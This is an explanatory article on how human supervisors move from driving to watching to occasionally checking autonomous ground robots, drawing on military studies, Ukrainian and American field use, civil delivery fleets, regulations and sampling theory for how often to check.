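# From continuous monitoring to occasional checking of autonomous ground robots: what it demands of human team members

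## What does the human do when a ground robot is driven, watched or only checked?

A ground robot is a vehicle that moves over land with nobody on board. Soldiers use these robots to look around corners, carry supplies and deal with bombs, and rescue workers send them into collapsed buildings and old mines. The small robots of the 2000s mostly needed a driver who steered by hand from a distance, usually through the robot's cameras. Engineers call this teleoperation. If a robot steers and navigates by itself, a person can watch it without a break while it works, which is continuous monitoring, or do something else and look in now and then. Each short look is a check. The person responsible for a robot acting on its own is its supervisor, whatever other work that person has.

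### One street, three arrangements

A squad has stopped at the corner of a street it cannot see into. It has a small tracked robot with a camera, and one soldier carries the controller. The squad leader wants to know what is in the street before anyone walks down it.

A soldier teleoperating a robot looks at the screen and little else. The camera gives a narrow view with poor depth, and the picture often arrives late, so the robot may reach a curb before the soldier sees it. The soldier has to decide how sharply to turn, whether the robot fits through a gap and whether to back up, while also answering the squad leader's question about what is in the street. Both hands are on the controls, so somebody else has to keep watch over the soldier. John Pye, an engineer who had tested a robot controller with troops in Afghanistan, said each robot needs at least two foot soldiers, one to control it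 and one to attend to the surroundings. His account is in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), which summarizes a 2004 workshop held by engineers and human factors researchers.

When the robot can follow a route by itself, the soldier marks the far end of the street on a map, sends the robot off and watches the video. The soldier no longer has to steer, but must still decide whether the shape in the doorway is a person, whether the robot is heading somewhere it shouldn't, and whether to stop it. The soldier's hands are free to use the radio. But the soldier is still watching the display and still needs a guard, so the squad's safety improves less than it might seem.

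A soldier who checks the robot only occasionally does more before it leaves, giving it a route and specifying what it should look for and what should make it halt. The soldier then covers a window or moves with the others, glancing at the display from time to time to see where the robot is, whether it is moving and whether the plan still makes sense. The soldier must also decide when to look again, a decision that drivers and constant watchers don't face.

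*The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2010) measured how much time an operator might save if software controlled a robot instead of the operator driving it. A robot supported a squad of five as they attacked a fixed position on open ground of about 75 by 25 meters. In some runs, one squad member drove the robot with a joystick. In others, software chose the robot's actions using sensors that the soldiers wore and carried. By default, the robot followed about five meters behind the machine gunner, but it could also bring ammunition or shield a soldier who had stopped firing. The operator spent 70 percent of the mission controlling the robot when he drove it and 10 percent monitoring it when software controlled it. Monitoring took only 2.9 percent when the first two software runs, during which he was still getting used to the vehicle, were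 excluded.

The developers tested their own system with a single operator. They also used very different methods to measure the two times, taking driving time from the joystick log and monitoring time from how long the operator held up his hand. The gap is large enough that it probably holds despite these problems, but the exact percentages should not be generalized to other settings.

### Supervisory control, function by function

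Monitoring and checking are both forms of supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine goals, lets it carry them out and steps in when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that the human usually performs in this order: planning the course of action, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening if necessary and learning from the result.

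Occasional checking reduces only the monitoring. The human still has to plan and give instructions, and these tasks matter more because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the plan and instructions were. For example, if a soldier forgets to tell the robot to halt at parked cars, the soldier will have to watch for them.

In a simulation described in the same review, participants acted as gunners who had to find and shoot targets and answer messages from their crew. At the same time, they either drove a ground robot, monitored one or managed a semi-autonomous one. They performed worse when they had to do several complex tasks at once. When the robot had some autonomy, they could focus their attention on the demanding work and step in only when necessary.

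The review reproduces a ten-level scale of autonomy. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The scale is useful for describing one decision at a time but misleading as a label for a whole robot, because the same robot can be at level 6 for steering and at level 1 for telling a civilian from a gunman.

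Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*, report an experiment in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city that divided a robot's job into three functions. These were noticing a possible target and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. The noticing and stopping was right 37 percent of the time when a human did everything, 58 percent when the human only identified objects, and 67 percent under full automation. A driver can evidently miss targets even with an unbroken view through the robot's camera. For identifying objects and choosing a response, human and machine together did better than either alone, except when the person's workload was high.

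What the human does depends as much on conditions as on functions. At a 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory described some 600 kilometers of test runs in which experimental vehicles covered 93 percent of the distance by themselves at one site and 96 percent in an urban area. They drove themselves for a smaller share of the time, about 88 percent, because the few stretches that needed a person were slow, with each intervention taking one to three minutes. Robin Murphy, who had led a robot team at the World Trade Center in September 2001, told the same workshop that operators had teleoperated every robot in the rubble because the ground was more complex than expected, the sensors were limited and users were not ready to accept anything else. These accounts are too old to show what robots can do now, but the pattern is general: the same robot may need a driver in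 rubble and only checks on a road, perhaps within a single mission.

Murphy's work also gives reason to expect less from self-driving, because her robots stood still most of the time while two people per robot studied the pictures and tried to work out what they were seeing. Better navigation would have freed very little of those people's attention. The squad at the corner is in a similar position. If the robot drives itself down the street perfectly but cannot recognize a gunman, someone still has to monitor the video continuously.

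### The cost of looking down

An operator is heads-down when looking at a control display and so not at their own surroundings. An operator in a tent or an armored vehicle can often work this way safely, but a soldier on foot is exposed to danger. Dorneich and colleagues point out that when shooting starts, the operator has to drop the controller, take up a weapon and work out what is going on before acting, and those few seconds may be critical. They also cite the Marine Corps' Urban Warrior exercises, where computer displays meant to improve awareness raised casualties because the marines were too absorbed in them.

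One proposed remedy was to put the display at the eye, so that the soldier could see both the street and the robot's video while walking. *Scaling Robotic Displays* (Redden, Pettitt and colleagues, 2010) tested this at Fort Benning, Georgia, with 36 soldiers from the Officer Candidate School, who on average rated their skill with ground robots at about beginner level. Each soldier teleoperated a PackBot, a small tracked robot, along a winding lane about 200 meters long and one meter wide. Tunnels, hills and tents hid the robot from its driver, and the soldiers had to find dummy bombs and silhouette targets visible only through the robot's camera.

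Every soldier went through the course four times, once with each combination of two displays and two ways of moving, in a balanced order. The handheld display was a 6.5-inch screen, and the helmet display was a much smaller screen on a goggle frame in front of one eye. In the halting technique, which the Army calls bounding, the soldier stood still while driving the robot ahead, then walked up to it and began again. In the continuous technique, the soldier walked while driving the robot. The averages below leave out one soldier whose results were extreme on every measure.

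| | Handheld, halting | Handheld, walking | Helmet, halting | Helmet, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 218 | 240 | 254 | 288 |
| Collisions with objects | 1.89 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Times off course | 2.14 | 3.31 | 4.66 | 5.34 |
| Items found | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Workload rating | 39.1 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 49.9 |

With the helmet display, the soldiers were slower, hit more objects, left the lane more often and reported more workload than with the handheld one, although they found about as many items. They complained of eyestrain 23 times with the helmet display and 4 times with the handheld one, and many had to close the other eye to keep the helmet display's picture in focus. A screen in front of the eye lets the wearer keep their head up, but it doesn't increase how much they can pay attention to at once.

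Soldiers who walked while driving the robot had more collisions, left the lane more often and found fewer items than when they halted to drive. All three differences were statistically significant, but only narrowly. Completion time and workload did not differ significantly. In the walking condition, the soldiers still stopped about five times per run, for an average total of 28 seconds with the handheld display and 42 seconds with the helmet display. Many had gone back to halting without meaning to, so the measured differences in accuracy are probably smaller than they would have been if the soldiers had kept walking.

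Redden and colleagues concluded that until robots navigate more autonomously, controlling one while walking is "beyond the multitasking ability of most Soldiers." Their experiment supports this for the robot tested, whose delayed video the soldiers blamed for several of their errors. The researchers also expected that reliable autonomy would let soldiers attend to their own route and move side by side with the robot, but they did not test this, because no robot in the experiment drove itself.

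### Two things to be aware of

Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defines it, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A soldier who works with a robot needs to be aware of their own surroundings, such as the windows above and the squad moving off to the left, and also of the robot and its surroundings, which may be a street away. Watching one takes visual attention away from the other, and good awareness of one does not imply good awareness of the other.

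On a seven-point scale, the Fort Benning soldiers rated their ability to keep up situation awareness at 4.89 when they halted to use the handheld display and 3.58 when they used the helmet display while walking. Several explained that halting let them attend to the robot while they stood still and to their own surroundings while they walked.

In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues had 64 students scout a simulated town with a robot that they either drove or sent along a set route with four stops. When the robot drove itself, the students answered questions about the situation better and reported a lower workload, but they did not find significantly more targets at the stops. Between stops, students who rated their own control of attention highly spotted more threats when they drove, while the others spotted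 more when the robot drove itself. All the students sat at a control station, where their extra tasks involved gauges and radio call signs, and none had to guard their own surroundings.

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation closer to a soldier's work, in which people managed a convoy's route and also looked for targets. More autonomy in the route planning improved performance and lowered workload overall. However, participants with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level of autonomy, and those who rated their control of attention as low did not benefit. The benefit of autonomy therefore depends on whether people make good use of the attention it frees, which varies from person to person.

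### What a check trades away

A more autonomous robot leaves the person managing it with free time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) propose neglect tolerance as a way to determine how that person can use the time. Neglect tolerance is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then attend to the robot to bring its performance back up. A robot can be left alone for longer when its work is simple and uniform than when it is complex and varied. Researchers have used neglect tolerance and interaction time to build formulas for the interval between checks.

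Neglect tolerance concerns the robot's performance, but the supervisor's knowledge of the robot can be badly out of date while the robot is still doing well. A soldier who looks up from the screen can watch the rooftops and the rest of the squad again, but knows a little less each second about where the robot is and what it has run into. In Endsley's terms, the soldier has stopped perceiving the robot and has to rely on foresight. The soldier might reason that the robot was at the second doorway and moves at walking pace, so it should now be near the parked car. If the guess is right, the next check takes a glance. If it is wrong, the soldier has to work out the robot's situation again before acting. The studies in the 2010 review by Chen and colleagues found that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after switching tasks, with delays of several seconds where automation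 was involved. In the worst case, the supervisor has lost track of the robot altogether and is out of the loop.

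## How far has practice moved from watching to checking?

In 2026, most of Ukraine's ground robots, which carry out thousands of missions a week, still depended on a remote driver or could do only a little on their own. Elsewhere, soldiers have let robots drive themselves in exercises and demonstrations, sometimes while operators watched the whole time. Civil delivery robots do more of their own driving, and one worker often oversees several, but may still spend long stretches watching camera feeds.

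### Ukraine's robots and their drivers

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October 2026, more than four times January's 7,511, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) total about 171,000 missions in ten months. The vast majority were supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a ground robot battalion, about 95 percent of robot tasks involve logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, War on the Rocks reported in 2026.

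The totals come from the ministry itself. Units earn points for successful missions and can trade the points for equipment, so they have a reason to log every run, although the military verifies each one through Delta, its battle-management software. The totals also leave out robots that never arrived, because they count only successes. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions, and his comrades lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back. The totals would presumably include only the seventh run. They also don't show whether a person or software drove the robots.

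Most Ukrainian ground robots remain remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to two retired American soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, whose view Military Times reported in September 2026. They give no percentage, but the way units work fits their description. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometers, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers or more. War on the Rocks notes that at typical speeds of up to 15 kilometers per hour, one mission may need hours of uninterrupted control. Operators switch between radio, satellite internet, fiber-optic cable and airborne relays to maintain the video link. If it breaks, the robot can get stuck in a crater or on an exposed road.

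Some trips take far longer than a robot's top speed would suggest. In March 2026, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to collect a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk. The route was about 12 kilometers each way, so the robot averaged roughly two kilometers per hour. A drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. If people steered the Bizon throughout, the rescue required more than a full working day of operator attention.

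These operators can give a screen their full attention more easily than the soldier at the street corner can. One of them, who goes by the call sign Akim, directs robot missions from a basement less than ten kilometers from the front, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. There he can look down at a screen without standing in the open. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. Teleoperated robots can deliver much of that benefit because they keep soldiers away from the danger. Autonomy would mainly save operators' time and make the robots less dependent on a video link.

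Reports of "robotized" operations are easy to misread as evidence that robots need little human attention. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small attack drones. War on the Rocks calls this kind of assault robot-only. Machines did go forward in place of infantry, but the vehicles needed human operators, as Mick Ryan (2026) points out in his history of ground robots at war. He also describes how Ukraine has since widened their use to breaching obstacles, laying mines, deceiving the enemy and guarding flanks in Operation Vivaldi, its 2026 counteroffensive around Lyman. This wider use doesn't necessarily mean that people can attend to the robots less closely.

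### From driver to dispatcher

One Ukrainian unit has reported something closer to self-driving. In October 2026, the National Guard's Lava regiment said that a robot had covered 93 percent of a 20-kilometer supply route in combat conditions without operator control. A person drove the remaining 1.4 kilometers manually. The news site Censor.NET relayed the regiment's account in *93% of route without operator*.

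A separate robot first travels the route and scans it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software turns the scan into a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply robot then uses this model to follow the route and its cameras to detect the road, roadsides and obstacles. The operator can change the route and set the speed for each stretch.

The claim comes from the regiment itself, and UNIAN overstated it by writing that the robot traveled nearly 20 kilometers without human intervention, although someone drove 1.4 kilometers by hand. Ninety-three percent is also a share of the distance. As with the Army test vehicles that Charles Shoemaker described, the robot's share of the driving time may have been smaller, if the stretch driven by hand was slow. A robot also had to survey the route beforehand, which makes sense for a supply run that a unit repeats often but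 doesn't help much on ground that nobody has crossed yet.

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", monitoring the vehicle's movement and intervening only where necessary. By his description, the operator has gone from driving to watching. UNIAN adds that operators who no longer steer can concentrate on mines and attack drones, so their freed attention stays on the same mission. Kopach wants one dispatcher to manage several robots at once, which would require looking away from each robot some of the time. The regiment has not claimed to have done this.

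Jamming may push operators from continuous watching to occasional checking. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that jams the satellite frequencies used by Ukraine's Starlink terminals. A teleoperated robot can't operate without its link. Kopach said that robots with the new software depend less on a continuous link. While the link is down, though, the operator can't watch the robot and has to wait for it to report again. Some units could therefore end up checking a robot only occasionally because they have no alternative, before anyone has established that it is reliable enough to leave alone.

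### American exercises

The clearest recent case of soldiers sending a robot off and turning to other things is a training exercise in early 2026. *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem*, by Marc Dibernardo and Dave Rowland of the Modern War Institute, describes how soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade loaded supplies onto a vehicle called ULTRA, entered a map grid and let it leave by itself, with nobody following with a controller. With four vehicles, the brigade made more than fifty autonomous runs, several of them longer than nine kilometers, and cut the time to distribute supplies on a drop zone by 52 percent. One vehicle carried supplies eight kilometers to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food.

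Dibernardo is the senior enlisted soldier of the brigade's own support battalion and argues that the Army should buy more of these vehicles, so his assessment is not neutral. He and Rowland do not say who kept track of the vehicles once they had left, how often that person looked, or how many runs needed rescuing. They acknowledge that the vehicles' performance in thick woods, mud and deep ruts is an open question. They also leave open whether running the vehicles should become a specialist's job or a collateral duty, which a soldier does on top of another job. That choice would largely determine how closely anyone watches the vehicles, because a specialist could watch them from departure to arrival, while a soldier with another job could only check on them occasionally.

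Another set of trials comes from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). RACER began in 2021 to produce off-road driving software that would work on any vehicle with suitable sensors. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise at the National Training Center in California. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) covers the exercise under the heading "No Babysitter Needed". Stuart Young, who managed the program, said a robot could replace human scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory.

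DARPA also uses the article to pitch the technology to private equity firms. It does not report how often soldiers had to intervene or what they were doing while the vehicles were away. The article is good evidence that soldiers could give the vehicles a reconnaissance task in a realistic exercise, but weak evidence that they could then stop paying attention to them.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

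DARPA showed about two dozen military and government visitors a more elaborate use of the same software at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026. The fullest account is OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an Army article. An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and assigned the search to four vehicles, three of which carried a drone. To set a route, the operator only had to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then sensed the terrain themselves.

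One vehicle went ahead along a track while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 meters away. The last vehicle came forward as the lead vehicle reached the top of the hill.

The software handled driving, detection and tracking. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image from the robot and decided how to respond. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." On the ten-level scale of autonomy, firing is therefore at about level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves, and steering is much higher. Similarly, an anti-drone turret needed human authorization in a recent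 Army breaching exercise at Fort Bragg.

At Fort Knox, operators sat in a room and followed the movements and communications of all four vehicles, although approving a shot takes only a moment and in principle they could have done other work until an image arrived. They may have kept watch because this was the first full test of the system and a live range demands caution, so their presence doesn't prove that the vehicles needed watching. But we can't tell from the demonstration how the vehicles would fare with a supervisor who looked in every few minutes. OKDiario notes that no figures on hits, failures or response times were published. DARPA scheduled a further test for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions, which should be more informative than a show for visitors, particularly if the soldiers have other work to do at the same time.

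### A proposed path to commanding robots

Rowland and Hester have set out where they think all this should lead. In their argument, as Military Times summarizes it, an Army brigade can't make use of large numbers of robots if each one needs a soldier controlling it continuously. They describe a progression in four steps:

1. Soldiers operate individual systems.
2. Soldiers supervise several systems at once.
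3. Soldiers coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.
4. Commanders direct autonomous formations through mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how.

These steps are a proposal for how the Army should develop, and no army has completed them. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are at the first step. *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the US Army's unmanned systems have been "operating one-to-one", without a network or common control. If that is right, the Army's ordinary units have not moved far beyond the first step either. The Fort Knox demonstration covered the second step and some features of the third. In an Army simulation, thirteen soldiers ran a mixed air and ground formation without their workload becoming unmanageable, but the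 ground vehicles did not have to drive through real mud.

The steps are probably less distinct in practice than they look in the list. Lava's operator drove part of the route and monitored the rest, and at Fort Knox the software chose the path while a person decided on the shot. A unit could easily be at the second step for moving supplies and at the first for everything else. The fourth step is a much bigger jump than the others. A commander who relies on mission command trusts a lieutenant to recognize when the plan no longer fits and to act sensibly or call for guidance. Military Times reports that the Army still has to work out what happens when a machine meets circumstances it was not programmed for. Rowland and Hester propose that brigades start training with large numbers of robots now, so that the failures show up at home stations.

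### Civil fleets

Civil operators face less danger and often work from a desk. Robot fleets make deliveries on college campuses and in hospitals, and they stock and sort goods in warehouses. According to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), each robot is mostly autonomous in practice, but the fleets still need people to supervise them and resolve problems, often with one operator monitoring several robots.

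Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of organizing that work. Some operators monitor the camera feeds continuously, while others manage by exception, responding when alerted that a robot needs attention. In both cases, operators of mature fleets spend long periods immersed in camera feeds. Watching even two robots can be demanding. In the test interface for *Attune*, a tool that tracks operators' eyes and helps them explain why their gaze moved, an operator follows six video streams, three for each of two robots.

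A company that advertises ten robots per worker may mean that each worker watches ten robots or that each answers requests for help from ten robots, which are very different jobs. The ratio also leaves out other people who keep the fleet moving. Interventions are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle from a robot's path, and a remote worker cannot do that.

Managing by exception also differs from occasional checking because the worker waits for alerts, so the robot or its software determines when the worker looks. Someone who chooses when to check may notice a problem that the robot has missed.

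### Duties to be present and duties to be available

The law sometimes determines whether a person may check on a machine only occasionally. California's workplace safety rules, as they stood in 2022, required any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to have an operator stationed at its controls, so a farmer had to put someone on a tractor even if it could steer itself. The rule could not guarantee that the operator paid attention, but it ruled out supervising the tractor through occasional checks from the farmhouse.

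Germany chose a different approach in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervision", a person who can switch it off remotely and who decides whether to allow the maneuvers it proposes when it can't continue within its own rules, for instance because a parked truck blocks the lane. This person must be available but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, so the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without help. The arrangement depends heavily on the vehicle detecting its own difficulties, because the person may not be watching when they occur.

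## How often should a robot be checked, and how often do people check?

How long a supervisor can look away from a robot depends on how much time and effort each look takes, how often the robot fails without reporting it, and how quickly a failure does harm. Checking every ten minutes or so may be enough if a failed robot only wastes time, but even every 15 seconds may not be often enough if it could run into somebody within seconds. Soldiers in one Army experiment could look as often as they liked and did so about every 12 seconds, but looking took them almost no time or effort.

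### Measuring how long a robot can go without attention

To measure neglect tolerance, researchers take the person's attention away from the robot. Crandall and Goodrich did this with secondary tasks in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*. The person gives the robot an instruction and then turns to something else, such as arithmetic problems, while software records the robot's performance. If the robot is heading for a goal, its performance can be the speed at which it gets closer, as a fraction of the best possible speed. Averaging the results over many such absences produces a curve of performance against time since the person turned away.

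Someone then has to decide how much performance is acceptable. A robot might work at 90 percent of its best speed just after an instruction, 70 percent after 40 seconds and 50 percent after 90 seconds. A unit that requires at least 70 percent could leave it alone for 40 seconds, or for 90 seconds if it accepted 50 percent. Two published neglect tolerances may therefore differ only because the researchers chose different minimum performance levels.

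A second curve starts when the person returns to the robot and rises as they work with it. This curve gives the interaction time. If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention after every 40 seconds of neglect, it takes up a fifth of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this kind of measure robot attention demand and use it to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working acceptably.

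Because the neglect curve is an average, it can hide differences between robots. An average of 75 percent could mean that every robot has slowed a little, in which case each check helps a little. It could also mean that three in four are working perfectly and the fourth is stuck, in which case only one check in four helps, but it helps a lot. To choose a checking interval for robots that get stuck, a supervisor needs to know how often that happens and how much each stuck minute sets back the work.

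### How quickly a look goes out of date

Engineers studied a similar problem long before anyone supervised ground robots, because pilots and plant operators had to keep track of many dials at once. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, assume that people look at an instrument to reduce their uncertainty about it. After each look, the uncertainty grows, partly because the pointer keeps moving and partly because people forget what they saw. They look again when it passes a critical level.

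Sampling theory sets a minimum checking rate for an observer who wants to know a reading at every moment. If the fastest part of a signal completes w cycles per second (its bandwidth), the observer must look at least 2w times per second to reconstruct the signal. A dial whose fastest full cycle takes a minute needs a look at least every 30 seconds. A robot's battery level changes over hours, while its distance from a pedestrian can change in a second or two, so no single interval suits everything a supervisor might want to know.

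The same theory also covers how long each look takes. In slightly simplified form, the share of the observer's time that one dial takes up is:

2w × [K log₂(A/E) + C]

Here A is the typical size of the signal's swings and E is the error the observer can accept. The logarithm gives the information in one look, in bits, and K is the time to take in one bit. C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and focusing. An observer who looks more often than 2w takes in less each time but still spends C on every look, so the total time goes up.

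For a pilot, C is a fraction of a second. The soldier at the street corner has to find a safe moment, look down and then take in the street again, so C can easily exceed the time spent reading the display. This is a reason for soldiers on foot to look at the display rarely and take in a lot each time.

People seem to follow the theory when the task is simple. According to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), Senders had five people watch six dials and found that they glanced more often at the faster ones, with glance frequency rising linearly with bandwidth. But he did not record the pointers' positions in sync with the eye movements, so he could not tell whether a pointer's position also affected when people glanced.

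A supervisor usually needs to decide only whether a value is too high, too low or within limits, which Senders and colleagues call check-reading, and rarely needs to reconstruct everything a robot did. The observer weighs the drawbacks of looking against the consequences of missing a value outside the limits, and looks when the probability of such a value becomes too high. When to look next therefore depends on what the last look showed. A robot in the middle of a wide, empty road can go unchecked for longer than one driving at the same speed along the edge of a ditch.

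Senders and colleagues also assume that people can attend to only one thing at a time, so when two things need attention at once, one has to wait. They treat this as a queue to estimate how often an observer will miss something. A soldier who intends to check a robot every minute may be on the radio when the minute is up. The actual interval between checks is therefore longer than planned, and longest when the soldier is busiest.

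Thomas Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for finding the interval between checks that most benefits a supervisor who adjusts a process as well as watching it. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls at each check using the best information available. The supervisor estimates the value of a check before making it, using a method called Bayesian preposterior analysis. This involves considering what the check might reveal, working out the best response to each possibility and weighting the gains by their probabilities.

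Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a robot is stuck, and that freeing it now would save five minutes. Checking it would save 30 seconds on average, so a check that takes 15 seconds is worthwhile. Just after a check, the chance that the robot is stuck might be only 1 percent. Another check would then save only 3 seconds on average, so the supervisor should carry on with other work.

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's sampling with the best possible strategy. The participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how long to wait between samples, knowing that both samples and errors counted against them. They tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. A laboratory task with explicit penalties is weak evidence about soldiers and robots, but the result is a reason not to assume that people left to themselves will check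 too seldom.

### An illustrative rule for the interval

This calculation is much simpler than Sheridan's and only illustrates how the main quantities interact. If a supervisor checks a robot every T seconds, and each check takes c seconds away from other work, then checking takes up a fraction c/T of the supervisor's working time.

Suppose also that the robot has silent failures, which it does not detect or does not report, at a rate of r per second. Since a failure can come at any point between two checks, it goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. If each unnoticed second costs L seconds of the supervisor's work, the average loss is rLT/2. The total cost per second is therefore:

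c/T + rLT/2

Frequent checks make the first term large and infrequent checks make the second term large. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c / rL)

At this interval, the supervisor loses exactly as much to checking as to unnoticed failures. The formula leaves out repair time because the supervisor has to spend it no matter when they discover the failure.

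If a check takes 15 seconds, the robot fails silently once every two hours, and each second the robot loses counts as half a second of the operator's time, the best interval between checks is about 657 seconds, or 11 minutes. Checks and lost robot time together then amount to 4.6 percent of the operator's time, a little under three minutes per hour. Checking every minute would raise the total to about 25 percent, nearly all of it spent looking at a robot that was working properly.

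Because of the square root, better autonomy reduces the need for checks much more slowly than it reduces the rate of silent failures. If engineers eliminate three-quarters of these failures, the best interval between checks only doubles, to about 22 minutes. To make it ten times longer, they would have to make silent failures a hundred times rarer, so that one occurred every 200 hours.

The same square root makes mistakes in the estimates less serious. Nobody knows the exact rate of silent failures, since they don't appear in the robot's log and people learn of them only through checks or accidents. Under these assumptions, a unit that believes failures are a quarter as frequent as they are will check half as often as it should, but its total cost will be only 25 percent above the minimum. Checking twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by the same 25 percent.

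The result depends more on the assumption that every check reveals a failure if there is one. A stationary robot may be stuck or waiting for a car to pass, and a quick look doesn't always show which. If each check reveals an existing failure only half the time, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval in the example drops from 11 minutes to a little over six. A display that reliably revealed failures at a glance could therefore save about as much attention as a large improvement in the robot.

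### Dangers that cannot wait for the next check

The rule assumes that harm accumulates steadily. This is reasonable for a supply robot stuck in mud, but a robot that drives into a person does nearly all its harm at once, and no later check can undo it. In such cases, the relevant interval runs from the first visible sign of danger to the last moment when somebody can still prevent the harm.

Suppose that a danger becomes visible 20 seconds before the robot reaches it, and that a person needs 8 seconds to grasp the situation and act. In the worst case, the danger appears just after a check, so the next check must start within 12 seconds. The 15-second check from the earlier example would take longer than that interval. Even with 3-second glances, the supervisor would be monitoring nearly continuously, spending a quarter of the time looking at the robot and interrupting any other work five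 times a minute.

The limit is the same however rare the danger is. If the danger occurs once a year, the average harm from failures is low and the square-root rule gives a very long interval, but anyone who relies on checks to prevent the accident still has to look every 12 seconds. A small delay also matters much more than before. If answering the squad leader keeps a soldier busy for 10 seconds, only 2 of the 12 seconds are left.

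For dangers that develop this quickly, the robot needs to be able to stop safely by itself. A stopped robot loses time, so the supervisor can go back to the calculation based on averages. As with Germany's driverless road vehicles, this works only if the robot recognizes the danger itself.

Otherwise, somebody has to change the task. At 1.5 meters per second, a brisk walking pace, the robot covers 30 meters in the 20 seconds of warning. At half that speed, it would take 40 seconds to cover the same distance, and checks could be 32 seconds apart. A planner could also choose a route without pedestrians. If the only danger is at known places, such as two road crossings on a half-hour trip, the supervisor can watch the robot there and leave it alone elsewhere. That takes far less attention than checking every 12 seconds and is safer than checking every 11 minutes.

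### How often soldiers chose to look

In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) let soldiers decide how often to hear from a robot. The participants were 29 soldiers from the Officer Candidate School at Fort Benning, with an average age of 27 and little experience with robots. On a computer, each saw a simulated Middle Eastern town from the viewpoint of a soldier walking a fixed route. Their main task was to click on enemy soldiers and armed civilians and ignore friendly soldiers and unarmed civilians.

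The soldiers never saw the robot, which was following its own route elsewhere in the town. They could click one of two buttons in the corner of the screen to get a report on the people near it, either as text or as a picture. The robot sent nothing unless they asked, and a new report became available only every 10 seconds. The soldiers' own task continued while they read.

The soldiers requested an average of 11.3 reports per route over eight routes, or one every 12.4 seconds. The researchers varied the difficulty of the main task by changing how many people appeared in each soldier's own surroundings. About one in eight of these people was a threat.

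| People appearing per minute | 15 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 91.4% | 96.6% | 87.9% |
| Reports requested per route | 11.7 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Standard deviation of requests | 7.3 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

At the busiest setting, the soldiers asked for about one report every 15 seconds, significantly fewer than at either of the other settings. They also found fewer threats than at the middle setting. The easiest and middle settings did not differ significantly on either measure. The soldiers did not rate the busiest setting as significantly more demanding, and their average workload rating was below 30 out of 100 at all three settings. The task was evidently easy throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how often soldiers would check when close to their limits.

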